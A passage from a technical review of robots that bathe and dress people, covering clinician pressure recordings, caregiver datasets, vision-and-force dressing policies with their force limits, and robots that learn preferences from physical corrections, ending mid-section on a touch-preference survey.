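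They then had to pose the robot's hand, which is foam with a fabric skin. Six motors bend it by pulling tendons sewn into the fabric. Because the foam can bend anywhere, the researchers had no formula for converting human joint angles into motor positions. They collected 9,491 right-hand poses from the back-washing captures, used software to pick 50 varied ones, and chose 20 of those that the foam hand could imitate. For each of the 20, they set the motors manually, pressing on the foam where the clinician's hand had touched the body. For any other pose, software finds the closest blend of the 20 and combines their motor positions in the same proportions.

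The robot replays a recorded stroke on a new body. This procedure does not train a policy, and the robot cannot decide where to wash next or when to stop.

### Matching the clinician's pressure

When the robot ran the calculated motion without touch feedback, it often lost contact with the manikin or pressed too hard, because the digital manikin differed slightly from the real one. At the stiffness of 2,000 N/m from the earlier spring example, a hand aimed 1 cm too deep pushes with 20 N, while one aimed 1 cm too high touches nothing. Some of the excess pressure was deliberate, as the researchers had placed the digital manikin slightly too far from the hand so that errors would tend towards pressing instead of missing. For most of the stroke, the total pressure was well above the clinician's, and the manikin visibly shook.

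The team then put one of the pressure gloves on the robot's hand and added a feedback loop. At each step, the controller adds up the readings from all the pads and compares the sum with the clinician's sum at the same point in the stroke. The arm moves slightly towards the body if the robot's sum is too low, and away if it is too high. Holding the arm to an exact target made it oscillate, so the researchers allowed a tolerance around the target.

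The feedback loop brought the pressure much closer to the clinician's and nearly stopped the shaking. It followed the rise and fall of her pressure better than its absolute level, and did not reproduce how she distributed the load over her hand, because the controller uses only the sum of the forces on the 65 pads. That sum is 6.5 N whether every pad registers 0.1 N or a single fingertip presses with 6.5 N. The controller responds the same way to both, although the fingertip puts far more pressure on the skin.

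The robot also moved at one-twentieth of the clinician's speed, so an average 17-second capture would take it more than five and a half minutes. An impact at that speed has one four-hundredth of the energy. The test is therefore evidence that the robot can control steady pressure on a still manikin, but it provides almost no evidence about contact at a clinician's pace.

Feedback also caused a new failure. Friction sometimes curled the foam fingers during a wipe, and the hand has tendons to bend its fingers but none to straighten them. The curled hand might never reach the target pressure, yet the controller kept driving the arm further into the manikin. Without feedback, the arm continued along its path and the fingers sprang back. A pressure target taken from a gentle caregiver can thus make a robot push harder when its hand loses its intended shape. The researchers added a timer that abandons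 a pressure target if the hand doesn't reach it in time.

The researchers write that the system is not ready for people, mainly because no existing software can estimate a moving person's pose and shape fast enough. Speed matters because the volunteers moved a lot, either by choice or because the washing pushed them.

### Designed strokes and imitated strokes

RABBIT, the 2024 Cornell robot described earlier, has washed real people, but none of its strokes came from recordings. Madan and colleagues wrote a separate motion for each task. For rinsing, the tool moves along the forearm twice in the same direction, so that its front edge collects soap while its back edge squeezes out water. Once the tool touches the skin, the controller prioritizes the target force over the planned position in the direction of pressing. This serves much the same purpose as the pressure feedback in the clinician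 study, except that the researchers chose RABBIT's target force themselves.

The eleven able-bodied participants had an average age of 24. Before the trials, the researchers lifted and dropped these participants' arms to help them practise lying limp. The twelfth participant was 45 and had lived with multiple sclerosis for 26 years. This person's forearm lay palm down, and although the team had not calibrated the robot for that position, the robot completed all three tasks. The participant complained mainly that soap and water stayed underneath the arm. Force measurements would not reveal that problem, and fixing it requires lifting the arm, which involves more force and puts the joints at risk.

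*SkinGrip* (Liu, Puthuveetil and colleagues, 2024) also used hand-designed contact. Its two soft fingers curl around a limb and have electrodes that sense how close the skin is. The controller adjusts the fingers until the readings reach thresholds set by the researchers. In 96 trials with 12 people, the soft fingers had average cleaning scores of 88.8% on arms and 81.4% on legs, far higher than those of a rigid, flat tool. A soft tool with a simple rule can evidently wash healthy limbs well, so learning is only worthwhile if it handles situations that the rule does not.

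In *VTTB*, Gu and Demiris (2024) instead trained a robot's washing motion by imitation. A camera captures the three-dimensional outline of the body part, and touch sensing adds local detail about the contact. Their policy is a Transformer, a neural network that learns how much weight to give each part of its input when it predicts the next action. A two-armed Baxter robot used it to wash a medical manikin, and they report that the method also worked on surfaces of other shapes and on human subjects. VTTB's policy learned from examples how to follow the curve of the body, whereas RABBIT's designers had to specify how its tool should cover an arm. The reported results are mainly about how accurately the robot follows the curve, which doesn't show that it can choose a safe force.

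In *Learning Bimanual Manipulation Policies for Bathing Bed-bound People*, Gu and Demiris (2024) went on to teach a robot to lift a limb with one arm and wash it with the other. They used reinforcement learning in simulation, with rewards designed to keep contact force within safe limits set by people. They then transferred the policies to the Baxter robot and a manikin, and added a force-tracking controller to cope with noisy real conditions.

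When the clinicians in the glove study used both hands, most of the high pressures came from the hand that steadied the body. A robot's lifting arm may therefore need closer monitoring than the arm that holds the sponge, and limiting force only at the sponge would leave the lifting arm without a limit.

### Occupational therapists and two manikins

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected a larger set of demonstrations for *OpenRoboCare*, with the sensors on the body receiving care. They recruited 21 occupational therapists, of whom 19 were final-year students and one had more than 40 years of clinical experience. Each therapist performed 15 tasks once on one of two manikins, which weighed 68 kg and 17 kg. Ten of the tasks were dressing or undressing, and one was a full sponge bath in bed. The 315 sessions total 19.8 hours.

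Each manikin wore 44 fabric force sensors covering its limbs and torso. Cameras and motion capture recorded the movements, glasses tracked where the therapists looked, and the therapists described their actions aloud. They typically looked at the next body part about two seconds before touching it, which suggests how far ahead a robot might need to plan.

Bathing usually involved light contacts of about 0.1 to 2 N, while turning or repositioning the body could take more than 20 to 30 N. The top of the bathing range is a fiftieth of the 100 N that Behrens and colleagues proposed as a pain-based limit for the forearm muscle. The bathing forces were low partly because the researchers had told the therapists to pat the skin gently. The therapists were also working on a manikin, which couldn't ask them to scrub harder.

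The manikin sensors do not show how concentrated the force was. Each covers about 320 cm² on average, so 2 N from a fingertip and 2 N from a flat hand can give the same reading. The gloves in the Carnegie Mellon study measure local pressure much better, but they would not have recorded contact from a caregiver's forearm, which the manikin sensors capture. Therapists often braced the body with the whole arm during a roll.

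The manikins were completely passive, so the therapists never had to respond to someone tensing up, helping with a lift or pulling away. Wu and colleagues, from the same Cornell laboratory, write that the people who most need robotic help are the least represented in existing datasets, and that collecting data from them is risky. The two datasets illustrate the problem, since one was recorded with young, healthy volunteers and the other with manikins.

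### Evidence of harm in recordings of normal care

Recordings of caregivers show that the normal amount of force depends on the purpose of the contact. A push of 25 N is routine when a therapist turns someone over but would be unusual in a washing stroke. A robot could use these recordings to detect when its force is unusual for the current task, then stop and check. This would catch some mistakes long before the force reached a general limit.

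Unusual contact is not necessarily harmful, though. A washing stroke of 6 N is three times the top of the therapists' range, but healthy volunteers in the pain experiments would hardly have noticed it. Nobody in either dataset had fragile skin, so the recordings do not show whether 6 N, or even 2 N, would injure someone who does. Safe examples alone do not show where a limit lies, so researchers who need one use other sources. *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (2026), which includes simulated scrubbing, takes its force limits from the pain thresholds of Behrens and colleagues.

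Recordings contain precautions, but often not the reasons for them. Before rolling a person over, the therapists lined up the trunk on the bed so that the roll would not trap a limb. Liang and colleagues know the purpose because an experienced therapist helped them interpret what they saw. A policy trained on the movements alone might copy the alignment, but it would have no example of a trapped arm to learn from about when the step matters most.

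Other choices protect the caregiver. To place a bedpan, the therapists either rolled the manikin onto its side or lifted its hips, and those with the heavier manikin rolled it because that took less effort. A robot with strong motors may not need to save effort, so it may have no reason to copy this choice.

The gaps in the clinicians' recordings are even harder to interpret. The face has no strong-pressure captures because it is sensitive, and that gap is useful information about harm. But the chest and pelvis are missing because of ethics restrictions, and the hands because the cameras could not track them well. The back has no full-assistance captures because nobody needs to hold it up. All these gaps look the same in the training data, so a policy cannot distinguish what the clinicians avoided from what the researchers could not record.

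The recordings also lack fast impacts, and the gloves would probably have missed most of any that occurred. In the earlier two-mass model, a collision with a free forearm lasts about $\pi\sqrt{\mu/k}$, or 19 milliseconds with the values used there. The gloves take a reading every 100 milliseconds, so they would have only about a one-in-five chance of taking one during such a collision. They also can't measure the sideways drag that might tear thin skin.

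More recordings would not necessarily make the data more representative. The gloves could not detect many mild strokes, so Lakshmipathy and colleagues recommend either more sensitive hardware or a focus on strong-pressure captures. The second option would be easier, but the dataset would then consist of the firmest handling and lose its only capture of the face and seven of its eight captures of the neck.

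People's reactions would be more informative. The cameras recorded the volunteers moving in response to the washing, but each capture contains only positions and pressures, not whether a stroke felt pleasant or sore. Madan and colleagues asked about comfort but adjusted the force only once, before the trials. A future study could combine recordings with comfort reports by having clinicians press gradually harder until the person says the stroke is no longer comfortable. That would give "mild" and "strong" a shared meaning and show where comfort ends for that person, but other evidence would still be needed to establish what force injures the skin.

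## Dressing moving arms with vision and force

The bathing robot that replayed clinicians' strokes worked only on a still manikin, because its software could not follow a moving person. Another group at Carnegie Mellon University has tested dressing robots on volunteers, who held their arms still in the first studies and moved them in later ones. Each trial begins with the robot's gripper holding the garment by its shoulder opening. The robot arm then pulls one sleeve over the person's hand, past the elbow and up to the shoulder.

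The sleeve hides the part of the arm it presses on, and it is hard to tell from a camera's view whether the sleeve has snagged on an elbow or is still sliding. The force on the gripper can show which is happening. The group's original policy did not use force, the next used it to reject risky movements, and the 2025 policy takes both force readings and the camera's view as input.

### A policy trained on still, simulated arms

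Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *One Policy to Dress Them All*, trained a dressing policy in simulation with reinforcement learning. The policy takes in a point cloud, the points a depth camera measures on visible surfaces, with each point labelled as arm, garment or gripper. It outputs the gripper's next small shift and turn. The researchers divided arm poses into 27 ranges and generated 50 poses in each, which made 6,750 combinations with five garments. When they trained a single policy on all the poses at once, it pulled the garment over only 34% of the simulated upper arm. They therefore trained one policy per range, then a final policy that learned partly by imitating all 27. With the final policy, the garment covered 68% of the upper arm.

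The reward mostly measured how far the sleeve had travelled. Progress along the upper arm counted five times as much as progress along the forearm, so that the robot would learn to turn at the elbow. The researchers subtracted points when the gripper came within 1 cm of the arm, and also when the garment's force $f$ on the arm passed a limit:

$$r_f=-0.001\,\max(f-1000,\;0)$$

The limit of 1,000 is in the simulator's own units, which do not correspond to newtons. Wang and colleagues chose it because the simulated cloth began to pass through the arm at about that load. The limit therefore reflects where the simulation becomes physically unrealistic and has no known relation to pain.

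A real robot then dressed 17 people aged 19 to 29 in 510 trials, 425 of which used the final policy. In those 425 trials, the sleeve covered an average of 86% of the whole arm and 71% of the upper arm, and it reached a marker four-fifths of the way up the upper arm 57% of the time. With the same policy, the sleeve reached the marker in all 50 trials on a manikin. The researchers suspect that the variety of human arms and people's small, unconscious movements explain the difference.

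Movement was a problem because the camera recorded the bare arm before each trial and the policy used that recording throughout, even after the sleeve had covered the arm. In a few extra trials with one participant, the robot coped with 5-degree changes at the shoulder or elbow and with continuous movements of up to 10 cm, but it failed when the elbow bent inwards by 10 degrees.

### Why simulated cloth gives no usable forces

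Some of the failed trials ended with the sleeve stuck on the arm. The simulator models cloth as particles joined by springs, and its garments were stretchier and more slippery than real ones. When the robot pulled too high above the arm, a simulated sleeve could still slide on, while a real one jammed. The simulator therefore gave wrong forces and rarely produced the jams that make real forces high.

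Researchers can tune a simulator to match the forces of a known garment on an arm in a fixed pose. But *Force-Constrained Visual Policy* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2023) points out that large errors remain when the garment deforms in ways the tuning data did not include.

Simulated force can still teach a robot that pulling harder is worse. In *Learning to Collaborate from Simulation for Robot-Assisted Dressing*, Clegg, Erickson and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated robot and a simulated person together, giving some of the simulated people weak muscles, stiff elbows or involuntary movements. With a reward designed for people dressing themselves, the robot shoved the person or stretched the garment against their neck. With a strong penalty on force from the start, robot and person avoided each other and the dressing failed. Starting with a weak penalty and strengthening it later produced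 both safer contact and a dressed arm. A policy trained this way can rank simulated pulls from gentle to rough, but it can't reliably predict how many newtons a real sleeve will put on a real elbow.

Trials with people provide real force measurements, but only from fairly gentle dressing. *Haptic Data Simulation for Robot-Assisted Dressing* describes trials that might injure the person as impractical and unethical.

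### Predicting the next force

Sun and colleagues kept the vision policy and added a second network, trained on real forces, that predicts how hard the next movement will pull. Its inputs are the point cloud $o$, the last five force readings $F$ and a proposed movement $a$. With $d(o,F,a)$ as the predicted force and $\pi(a\mid o)$ as the probability that the vision policy gives to the movement, the robot looks for

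$$\max_a\;\pi(a\mid o)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(o,F,a)\le 5.4\ \text{N}$$

It does this by sampling movements. Suppose the vision policy assigns a high probability to pulling straight on, a moderate one to a wider turn around the elbow and a low one to backing off. If the predicted forces are 7 N, 4 N and 2 N, and only the first exceeds the limit, the robot discards the straight pull and makes the wider turn, which is the more probable of the remaining two. If every sampled movement exceeds the limit, the robot makes the one with the lowest predicted force.

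The training data came from 11 people aged 22 to 50, who each held their arms still for 24 trials, 264 in all. In a third of the trials, the robot followed the vision policy unaltered. In another third, it occasionally made a random movement, so that the network would also learn from actions the policy didn't usually produce. In the rest, it used a filter trained on the same person's earlier trials.

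The researchers then tested one general force model on 10 new people aged 19 to 36, in 240 trials, again with still arms. The robot covered 81% of the arm with the filter and 71% without it. To measure excess force, they averaged the amount above the limit over all $T$ steps:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max(0,\;f_t-5.4)$$

The result was 0.089 N with the filter, compared with 0.34 and 0.39 N for the two versions without it. The filter probably also improved the dressing because a sleeve pulls harder as it starts to jam, so avoiding high force also meant avoiding snags.

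An average of this kind hides peaks. In a trial of 50 steps, a single pull of 9.85 N gives the same score as an excess of 0.089 N at every step. At about 4% of steps, none of the sampled movements had a predicted force under the limit, and the robot moved anyway. The network's average error was 0.006 N on the people it had trained on and 0.048 N on the new people. Both errors are tiny, but they mostly reflect ordinary steps, and the prediction matters most at the rare step where the sleeve is about to catch. A filter that relies on a learned prediction therefore gives weaker protection than a calculated bound on the arm's force or energy.

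Sun and colleagues also set the 5.4 N limit by hand, based on the forces in successful trials and their judgment that it would be comfortable. They stopped a trial if the measured force passed 15 N. All participants wore short-sleeved T-shirts, so the results may not hold for someone who needs a jacket pulled over a long-sleeved shirt.

An alternative was to train one policy on vision and force together. In the researchers' simulations, the force model needed 225 trials to adapt to a simulator with different physics, while the combined policies needed about 8,000, which would be too many to run with volunteers.

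### Rewards for 192 recorded trials

Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, found a way to train on vision and force together with far fewer trials. They first retrained the vision policy in simulation with only the visible part of the arm as input. The simulated arms still didn't move, because the simulator became unstable when cloth touched a moving limb. The researchers then had this policy dress eight people aged 21 to 29 while they moved their arms. Each person performed eight arm motions in each of three garments, for a total of 192 trials. The researchers asked them to move more slowly than they naturally would.

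The robot's performance in these recordings is mediocre, and the sleeve sometimes snags. To learn better behavior from them, the training method needs a score for each step. A simulator can calculate how far the sleeve has moved up the arm, but in a real trial only images and force readings are available. Hao and colleagues therefore trained a reward model to provide the score, using comparisons between pairs of images. For 4,000 pairs, a vision-language model (a network that takes in both images and text) judged which image was closer to showing a dressed arm. For another 4,000, the researchers labeled the later image from a trial as the better one. They combined the two methods because the second is wrong when the sleeve has jammed, and the vision-language model is unreliable when images are ambiguous.

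The reward model gives each recorded step $i$ a score $r_i$, and training adjusts the scores to fit the comparisons:

$$P(i\text{ is better than }j)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}$$

Scores of 0.8 and 0.3, for instance, mean a 62% chance that the higher-scoring step is better. In a test with three participants, a policy trained on the mixed labels covered 73% of the upper arm. Coverage was 66% with labels from the vision-language model alone and 61% with labels from timing alone. Each version had only nine trials, so the ranking is tentative.

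None of these labels measures comfort, since a dressed arm looks the same whether or not the dressing hurt. Force enters through a separate penalty, where $\lVert\mathbf f\rVert$ is the measured force in newtons:

$$r_{\text{total}}=r_{\text{progress}}-0.1\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{\lVert\mathbf f\rVert}{8}\right)^{2}$$

The penalty is 0.025 points for a force of 4 N and 0.1 points for 8 N, where it stops growing. Hao and colleagues chose 8 N because 95% of the forces in their recordings were below it, so the limit is based on what the earlier policy usually did, not on what people can bear. The penalty is therefore the same for 17 N as for 9 N, though 17 N is nearly twice the force. Only the emergency stop, which is separate from the policy, treats very high forces differently.

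### Force readings that change the visual features

The vision network turns the point cloud into features, which are numbers that describe the scene. Hao and colleagues added small layers that convert the force reading $\mathbf f$ into a multiplier $\gamma$ and an offset $\beta$ for each feature $h$:

$$h'=\gamma(\mathbf f)\,h+\beta(\mathbf f)$$

For example, a feature might have the value 0.5 when the sleeve opening is near the elbow. While the garment is slack, a multiplier of 1 and an offset of 0 leave that value unchanged. If the garment pulls back hard, a multiplier of 2 and an offset of 0.1 change it to 1.1, and the rest of the network can then choose a wider turn even though the camera's view is the same. Real features are seldom this easy to interpret, and the multipliers and offsets are learned in training. Combining force with vision makes sense because a small change in elbow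 angle under the sleeve can cause a snag without moving any visible point, while high force alone does not show where the elbow is.

For the training itself, the researchers used implicit Q-learning, a form of offline reinforcement learning. It estimates each recorded action's advantage $A$, which is how much more reward the action leads to than is usual in that situation. The policy then learns to imitate the recorded actions, with greater weight on the better ones:

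$$\max_\theta\sum_t e^{\eta A(o_t,a_t)}\,\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t)$$

The designer chooses $\eta$. If $\eta$ is 0, every action counts equally and the method is behavioural cloning. If $\eta$ is 3, an action whose advantage is 0.5 counts about 20 times as much as one whose advantage is −0.5.

### Twelve people and seven arm motions

Hao and colleagues tested the new policy on 12 people aged 21 to 39, using two new garments with long, narrow sleeves and no stretch. The participants used a phone, rubbed their face, waved, scratched their head, lowered their arm, reached for a bottle or improvised. The project page of *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* lists four of these (phone use, face rubbing, waving and improvising) as absent from the training data, but the paper's appendix mentions only three new motions. Each person had 14 trials with the new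 policy and four with each of the two older ones, for a total of 264 trials, 168 of them with the new policy.

A trial ended when the sleeve covered the shoulder, the participant asked to stop, or the measured force passed 18 N. It also ended after 80 steps, or after more than 10 steps without progress. Hao and colleagues cite the 2023 study for the force limit, but that study used a limit of 15 N, and they do not explain the increase.

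On average, the new policy covered 85% of the arm and 74% of the upper arm. Coverage of the whole arm was 92 or 93% during waving, phone use and reaching for the bottle, but only 60% when participants lowered their arm. According to the project page, the robot adjusted its route, for example by pulling the sleeve further behind the elbow when the arm was more bent.

In the 48 trials that tested all three policies on the same motions and garments, participants generally agreed that the new policy dressed them successfully, comfortably and with appropriate force. They rated the older policies lower, and the differences were statistically significant except on robustness to their movements, where the new policy was not rated clearly higher than the vision-only policy. That is an awkward result for a system built to handle movement, though four trials per person with each older policy is a small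 sample.

Hao and colleagues chose large motions as a stress test for tremor, spasticity and shifts in posture. But unlike someone scratching their head, a person having a spasm can't stop when the sleeve tightens. The participants were all under 40, and 168 trials are too few to learn much about rare injuries. The robot needed about a second for each step, mainly to find the garment in the camera image, so a sudden jerk could be over before the policy computed its next movement.

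### Why imitation and the force filter did worse

The researchers ran a more controlled comparison in a second simulator, whose simplified people have cylindrical arms that can move. They collected 204 trials there on a medium-sized body and used them to adapt several versions of the system. They then tested each version in 1,680 trials on four body sizes, with three garments and 14 motions. The table shows the share of the upper arm that the sleeve covered.

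| Version | Medium body | Extra-large body | Average of four bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full 2025 method | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Full method, but with the vision network frozen | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Same network, without the earlier training in simulation | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Full method, but trained by behavioural cloning | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| Vision network adapted, without force | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
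| Vision policy with the 2023 force filter | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Vision policy alone | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

Behavioural cloning used the same network and recordings as the full method, so the gap between 0.45 and 0.64 comes from the learning rule. Hao and colleagues think the learning rule mattered because of the quality of the data. The vision policy that made the recordings covered less than half of the upper arm, and behavioural cloning copies its mistakes, while reinforcement learning can favour the better parts of the recordings. This is good evidence against copying a robot that performs poorly, but it has little bearing on copying a skilled caregiver.

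The force filter added almost nothing to the vision policy here, although it had raised coverage from 71% to 81% on real, still arms. The researchers offer two reasons. First, the filter predicts force from the robot's next movements, but when the person moves too, the arm's future position is uncertain and the person may pull the garment unexpectedly. For example, a movement predicted to produce 3 N can end in a 12 N pull if the arm drops as the robot moves. Second, the filter is designed to keep force low, while the 2025 policy learned directly which movements get the sleeve on.

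Another cause may be that the filter mostly chooses among movements the vision policy proposes, and these were often poor when the arms moved. The filter's force limit in this test was also loose. It allowed a total of 40 N over the next five steps, so one pull of 20 N followed by four of 5 N would have been acceptable.

All the figures in the table measure coverage, so they can't be used to tell which version pressed less. They are strong evidence that force readings help a robot dress a moving simulated arm, since the version adapted without force reached only 0.44.

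### How and why trials stopped

The appendix on failures in the human study illustrates two unsuccessful trials. Hao and colleagues do not report how many of the 168 trials stopped for each reason, so readers can't tell how often the force passed 18 N or how often a participant asked to stop. The average coverage doesn't show this either, because a trial that ends at 60% lowers the average by the same amount whether it ended because the robot stopped making progress or because it pulled with 19 N. For judging safety, a count of the force stops would be more useful than the 85% average coverage.

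In one of the illustrated trials, the participant lowered their arm and the sleeve caught beneath the elbow. The researchers suggest this happened because the garment hid almost the whole arm from the camera and because participants making this motion often pulled the sleeve and gripper down with considerable force. The garments in the training trials had wide or stretchy sleeves, so the recordings probably contain few pulls of this kind. The situation was therefore out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the policy's training data. It also produced the highest forces, so learned gentleness would matter most there.

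The other trial failed without any reported high force. While the participant scratched their head, the stretched garment hid the elbow, and the robot began its inward turn with the sleeve still on the forearm. By the time the arm came back down, the gripper was in front of the person's body, moving sideways without making progress. A force stop doesn't react to this kind of error until the gripper hits something. The rule about 10 steps without progress catches it, but at one second per step that takes more than 10 seconds.

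### Force at the wrist and pressure on the skin

The 18 N limit applies to the force at the gripper, which the robot estimates from its joint torques. The estimate is noisy, so the 2025 policy uses a smoothed version, which lowers and delays short peaks. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that such a reading only approximates the force on the person.

With a tight cuff, the force on the arm can be much larger than the force the gripper measures. If the cloth around a forearm is under a tension of 5 N, it pushes inwards with a total force of $2\pi\times5$, or about 31 N. The pushes from opposite sides cancel, so the gripper registers none of it. On a forearm with a radius of 4 cm, a cuff 3 cm wide would press with about 0.4 N/cm², which is harmless to healthy skin for a short time. The same tension in a seam 2 mm wide would press with about 6 N/cm².

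The gripper's reading can also understate the force on an elbow. If a sleeve runs over an elbow bent at a right angle and snags on the far side, and there is little friction, the cloth pulls equally hard on both sides of the bend. The elbow then bears about 1.4 times the force at the gripper, or about 25 N when the gripper measures 18 N.

These forces are all much smaller than the 100 N that Behrens and colleagues proposed for the forearm muscle. But a sleeve mostly drags along the skin, and the pain experiments did not measure dragging, so it is unclear whether 18 N is a cautious limit for people with thin skin.

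### Following a moving arm by sight

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University have since handled moving arms without using force to guide the robot. In *Dressing in Motion*, they criticise the Carnegie Mellon system for its limited ability to adapt in real time. They collected 210 demonstrations by steering a robot remotely while volunteers held their arms still in various poses. They used these to train a diffusion policy, which starts with random movements and removes the randomness step by step until a plausible sequence remains. This form of imitation learning avoids a common problem with simple cloning, in which a policy averages demonstrations that pass an elbow on the left with others that pass it on the right, and so steers the robot into the elbow.

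The software then uses geometry to account for the arm's movement. The camera tracks the patch of bare arm just ahead of the sleeve. If that patch rises by 3 cm, the software raises the gripper's target by 3 cm, with a cap on the adjustment to prevent jerks. Each update of the arm's position takes less than 10 milliseconds on average.

Nine people took part in 252 trials, 36 per method, and kept their arm still until the hand was in the sleeve. The method covered 88% of the arm on average. This isn't directly comparable with Carnegie Mellon's 85%, because the two studies used different motions and garments. The tracking raised coverage from 50% to 83% with a windbreaker but didn't improve it with a vest or a shirt. In a separate test, coverage began to fall when the arm swung 80 to 100 cm about once a second.

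So imitation can work well for dressing when the demonstrations are good, and much of the difficulty with moving arms seems to be knowing where the arm is. But the camera still can't detect a snag under the cloth. The Hong Kong researchers set their robot's safety threshold for force at the tool to 120 N, more than six times the force at which the Carnegie Mellon robot stopped.

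## Corrections and touch preferences given during contact

A person can push against the robot's arm or make a remark such as "softer on my stomach" while the robot can still change its movement. The comfort ratings in the bathing and dressing studies came after the contact had ended.

In an early experiment of this kind, a person pulled a child-sized robot to its feet by the hands and then judged whether the attempt had succeeded. Ikemoto, Ben Amor and colleagues used these judgments to teach the robot when to change posture (*Physical Human–Robot Interaction: Mutual Learning and Adaptation*, 2012). A push gives a robot more specific feedback than a judgment of the whole attempt.

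### A push as evidence about the task

Under ordinary impedance control, a robot arm returns to its planned path as soon as the person pushing it lets go. If that path runs too close to the person's face, they have to keep holding the arm away until it has passed. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) proposed that the robot instead treat the push as evidence that its objective is wrong.

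The robot describes each possible path $\xi$ by a list of features $\Phi(\xi)$, such as the path's length or its distance from the person. A list of weights $\theta$ sets how much each feature matters, and the planner chooses the path with the highest score, $\theta\cdot\Phi(\xi)$. The person knows what the weights should be, but the robot has only an estimate.

A push happens at one instant, while the score belongs to a whole path. The software therefore bends the planned path $\xi_R$ in the direction of the push to estimate the path $\xi_H$ that the person wanted:

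$$\xi_H=\xi_R+\mu A^{-1}U_H$$

Here $U_H$ contains the push at the current moment and zeros at all other times. The matrix $A^{-1}$ spreads the push over neighbouring points so the path bends instead of kinking, and $\mu$ sets how far it bends.

The researchers assume that people tend to push towards higher-scoring paths but don't like to push far:

$$P(\xi_H\mid\xi_R,\theta)\propto e^{\,\theta\cdot\Phi(\xi_H)-\lambda\lVert\xi_H-\xi_R\rVert^2}$$

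They then look for the weights that best explain the corrections so far without straying too far from the starting weights. After some approximations, this gives a simple update rule:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{old}}+\alpha\,\big(\Phi(\xi_H)-\Phi(\xi_R)\big)$$

If the corrected path has more of a feature than the planned path, the robot increases that feature's weight. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The robot then replans the movement with the new weights and continues.

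### An example with two features

Suppose a robot arm carries a sponge past a person's face. Its software scores each path from 0 to 1 on clearance from the face and on directness, with starting weights of 0.2 for clearance and 1.0 for directness. The person pushes the arm away, which bends its path. The new path scores 0.4 higher on clearance and 0.1 lower on directness, so with a learning rate of 0.5, the clearance weight rises to 0.4 and the directness weight falls to 0.95.

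| Path | Clearance | Directness | Score with old weights | Score with new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.975 |
| Corrected | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.94 | 1.04 |

The corrected path scored lower than the planned path before the push but scores higher afterwards. Because the weights apply to the whole plan, the robot will also give the face more room on the way back, without a second push.

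The loss of directness was a side effect that the person may not have intended. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) tested a version that changes only the weight of the feature that moved most, which would make the weights in the example 0.4 and 1.0. They simulated a person whose clumsy pushes also tended to pull the robot towards their own body. This person had to correct the robot at 5.24 time steps on average when the robot updated every weight, and at 3.56 when it updated one weight at a time.

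### Ten people and a cup

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the original method on ten people aged 18 to 34, all with technical backgrounds. A robot arm carried a cup to a table in 15 seconds, and the participants had to push the arm to make it keep the cup upright, carry the cup lower or avoid a laptop. Each participant did every task twice with the learning robot and twice with a robot that only yielded to the push and then sprang back.

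With the learning robot, participants used less force, pushed for less time and got a path closer to the target, all by statistically significant margins. On a seven-point scale, the robot's score for understanding what the participant wanted rose from 1.70 to 5.10, and its score for collaboration rose from 1.80 to 4.80. The learning robot scored no higher for predictability, at 4.70 against 4.90. One participant said that after a hard push it sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode". Unpredictability could matter more in a bath than at a table, since a person who doesn't know what the arm will do next may tense up or pull away.

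The researchers chose the correct path and showed it to the participants beforehand. Their experiment is good evidence that people can communicate a known goal by pushing the robot, but it provides little evidence about private preferences. The robot's task also did not involve touching anyone's body.

In a second study, twelve people taught the robot with both update rules. Changing one weight at a time worked better when two weights were wrong. When only the weight for height above the table was wrong, this rule protected the weight for the cup's angle from unwanted changes but left a larger error in the height. Neither rule reduced how hard or how long people pushed.

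### What a push can mean

Designers have to supply the features in advance. If someone pushes the sponge away because it is rubbing a bruise, but the only features are clearance and directness, the update will change those two weights without accounting for the bruise. The robot may then keep away from the face and press on the bruise again.

A force on the arm may not be a correction. In *SixthSense* (2026), a humanoid robot is programmed to stand up when someone pulls its arm. A person in a bath might grab the robot's arm for balance, or hit it during a spasm, and the 2017 rule would change the weights in either case.

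The rule also gives stronger people more influence. The path bends in proportion to the push, so a push half as hard changes the weights by roughly half as much. A designer could raise $\mu$ or $\alpha$ for a weak person, but tremors and accidental knocks would then change the weights more too.

The timing of a correction is also informative. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, analysed 876 corrections by 120 people supervising a robot arm as it moved objects. Because a hurried correction is seldom ideal, they assume only that the corrected movement is better than what the robot was about to do. They also assume that the person saw each moment before the correction as slightly worse than the one before it.

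In their tuning tests, a model trained on this second assumption predicted the time remaining until the correction with an average error of about 0.9 seconds. It did about as well on people not in the training data. A care robot with such a forecast might ease off before anyone had to push. But Wang and Fitzgerald tested the model only on trials that ended in a correction, and they gave it the true goal of the task, so the result doesn't show how often it would predict a correction that never came. They have not yet used the model to control a robot.

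### Comfort ratings for 37 body regions

*PrioriTouch* (Madan, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from the Cornell laboratory that built RABBIT, uses feedback to learn about touch itself. It deals with a robot that touches a person with several parts of its arm at once. To wipe someone's upper arm from across the bed, the robot may have to rest its forearm on their torso. If it lifts the forearm, it may press harder on the shoulder.

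Testing forces on people until they complain would be unpleasant and possibly dangerous, so the researchers began with a survey. They asked 98 people aged 32 to 77 to imagine a home-helper robot with a soft, inflated body, and to mark on a drawing of 37 body regions where it could touch them. The questions covered practical help, emergencies and sympathetic touch. Forty-nine respondents reported a disability and 42 were 65 or older, so the group was much more like the people who need care than the volunteers in the pain experiments were. However, they answered using a drawing, and no robot touched them.

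Arms and hands were the most popular regions. Many respondents also accepted touch on the back when they imagined needing firm support, but few accepted it on the buttocks or genitals. The researchers converted the answers into a force threshold for each body part $b$:

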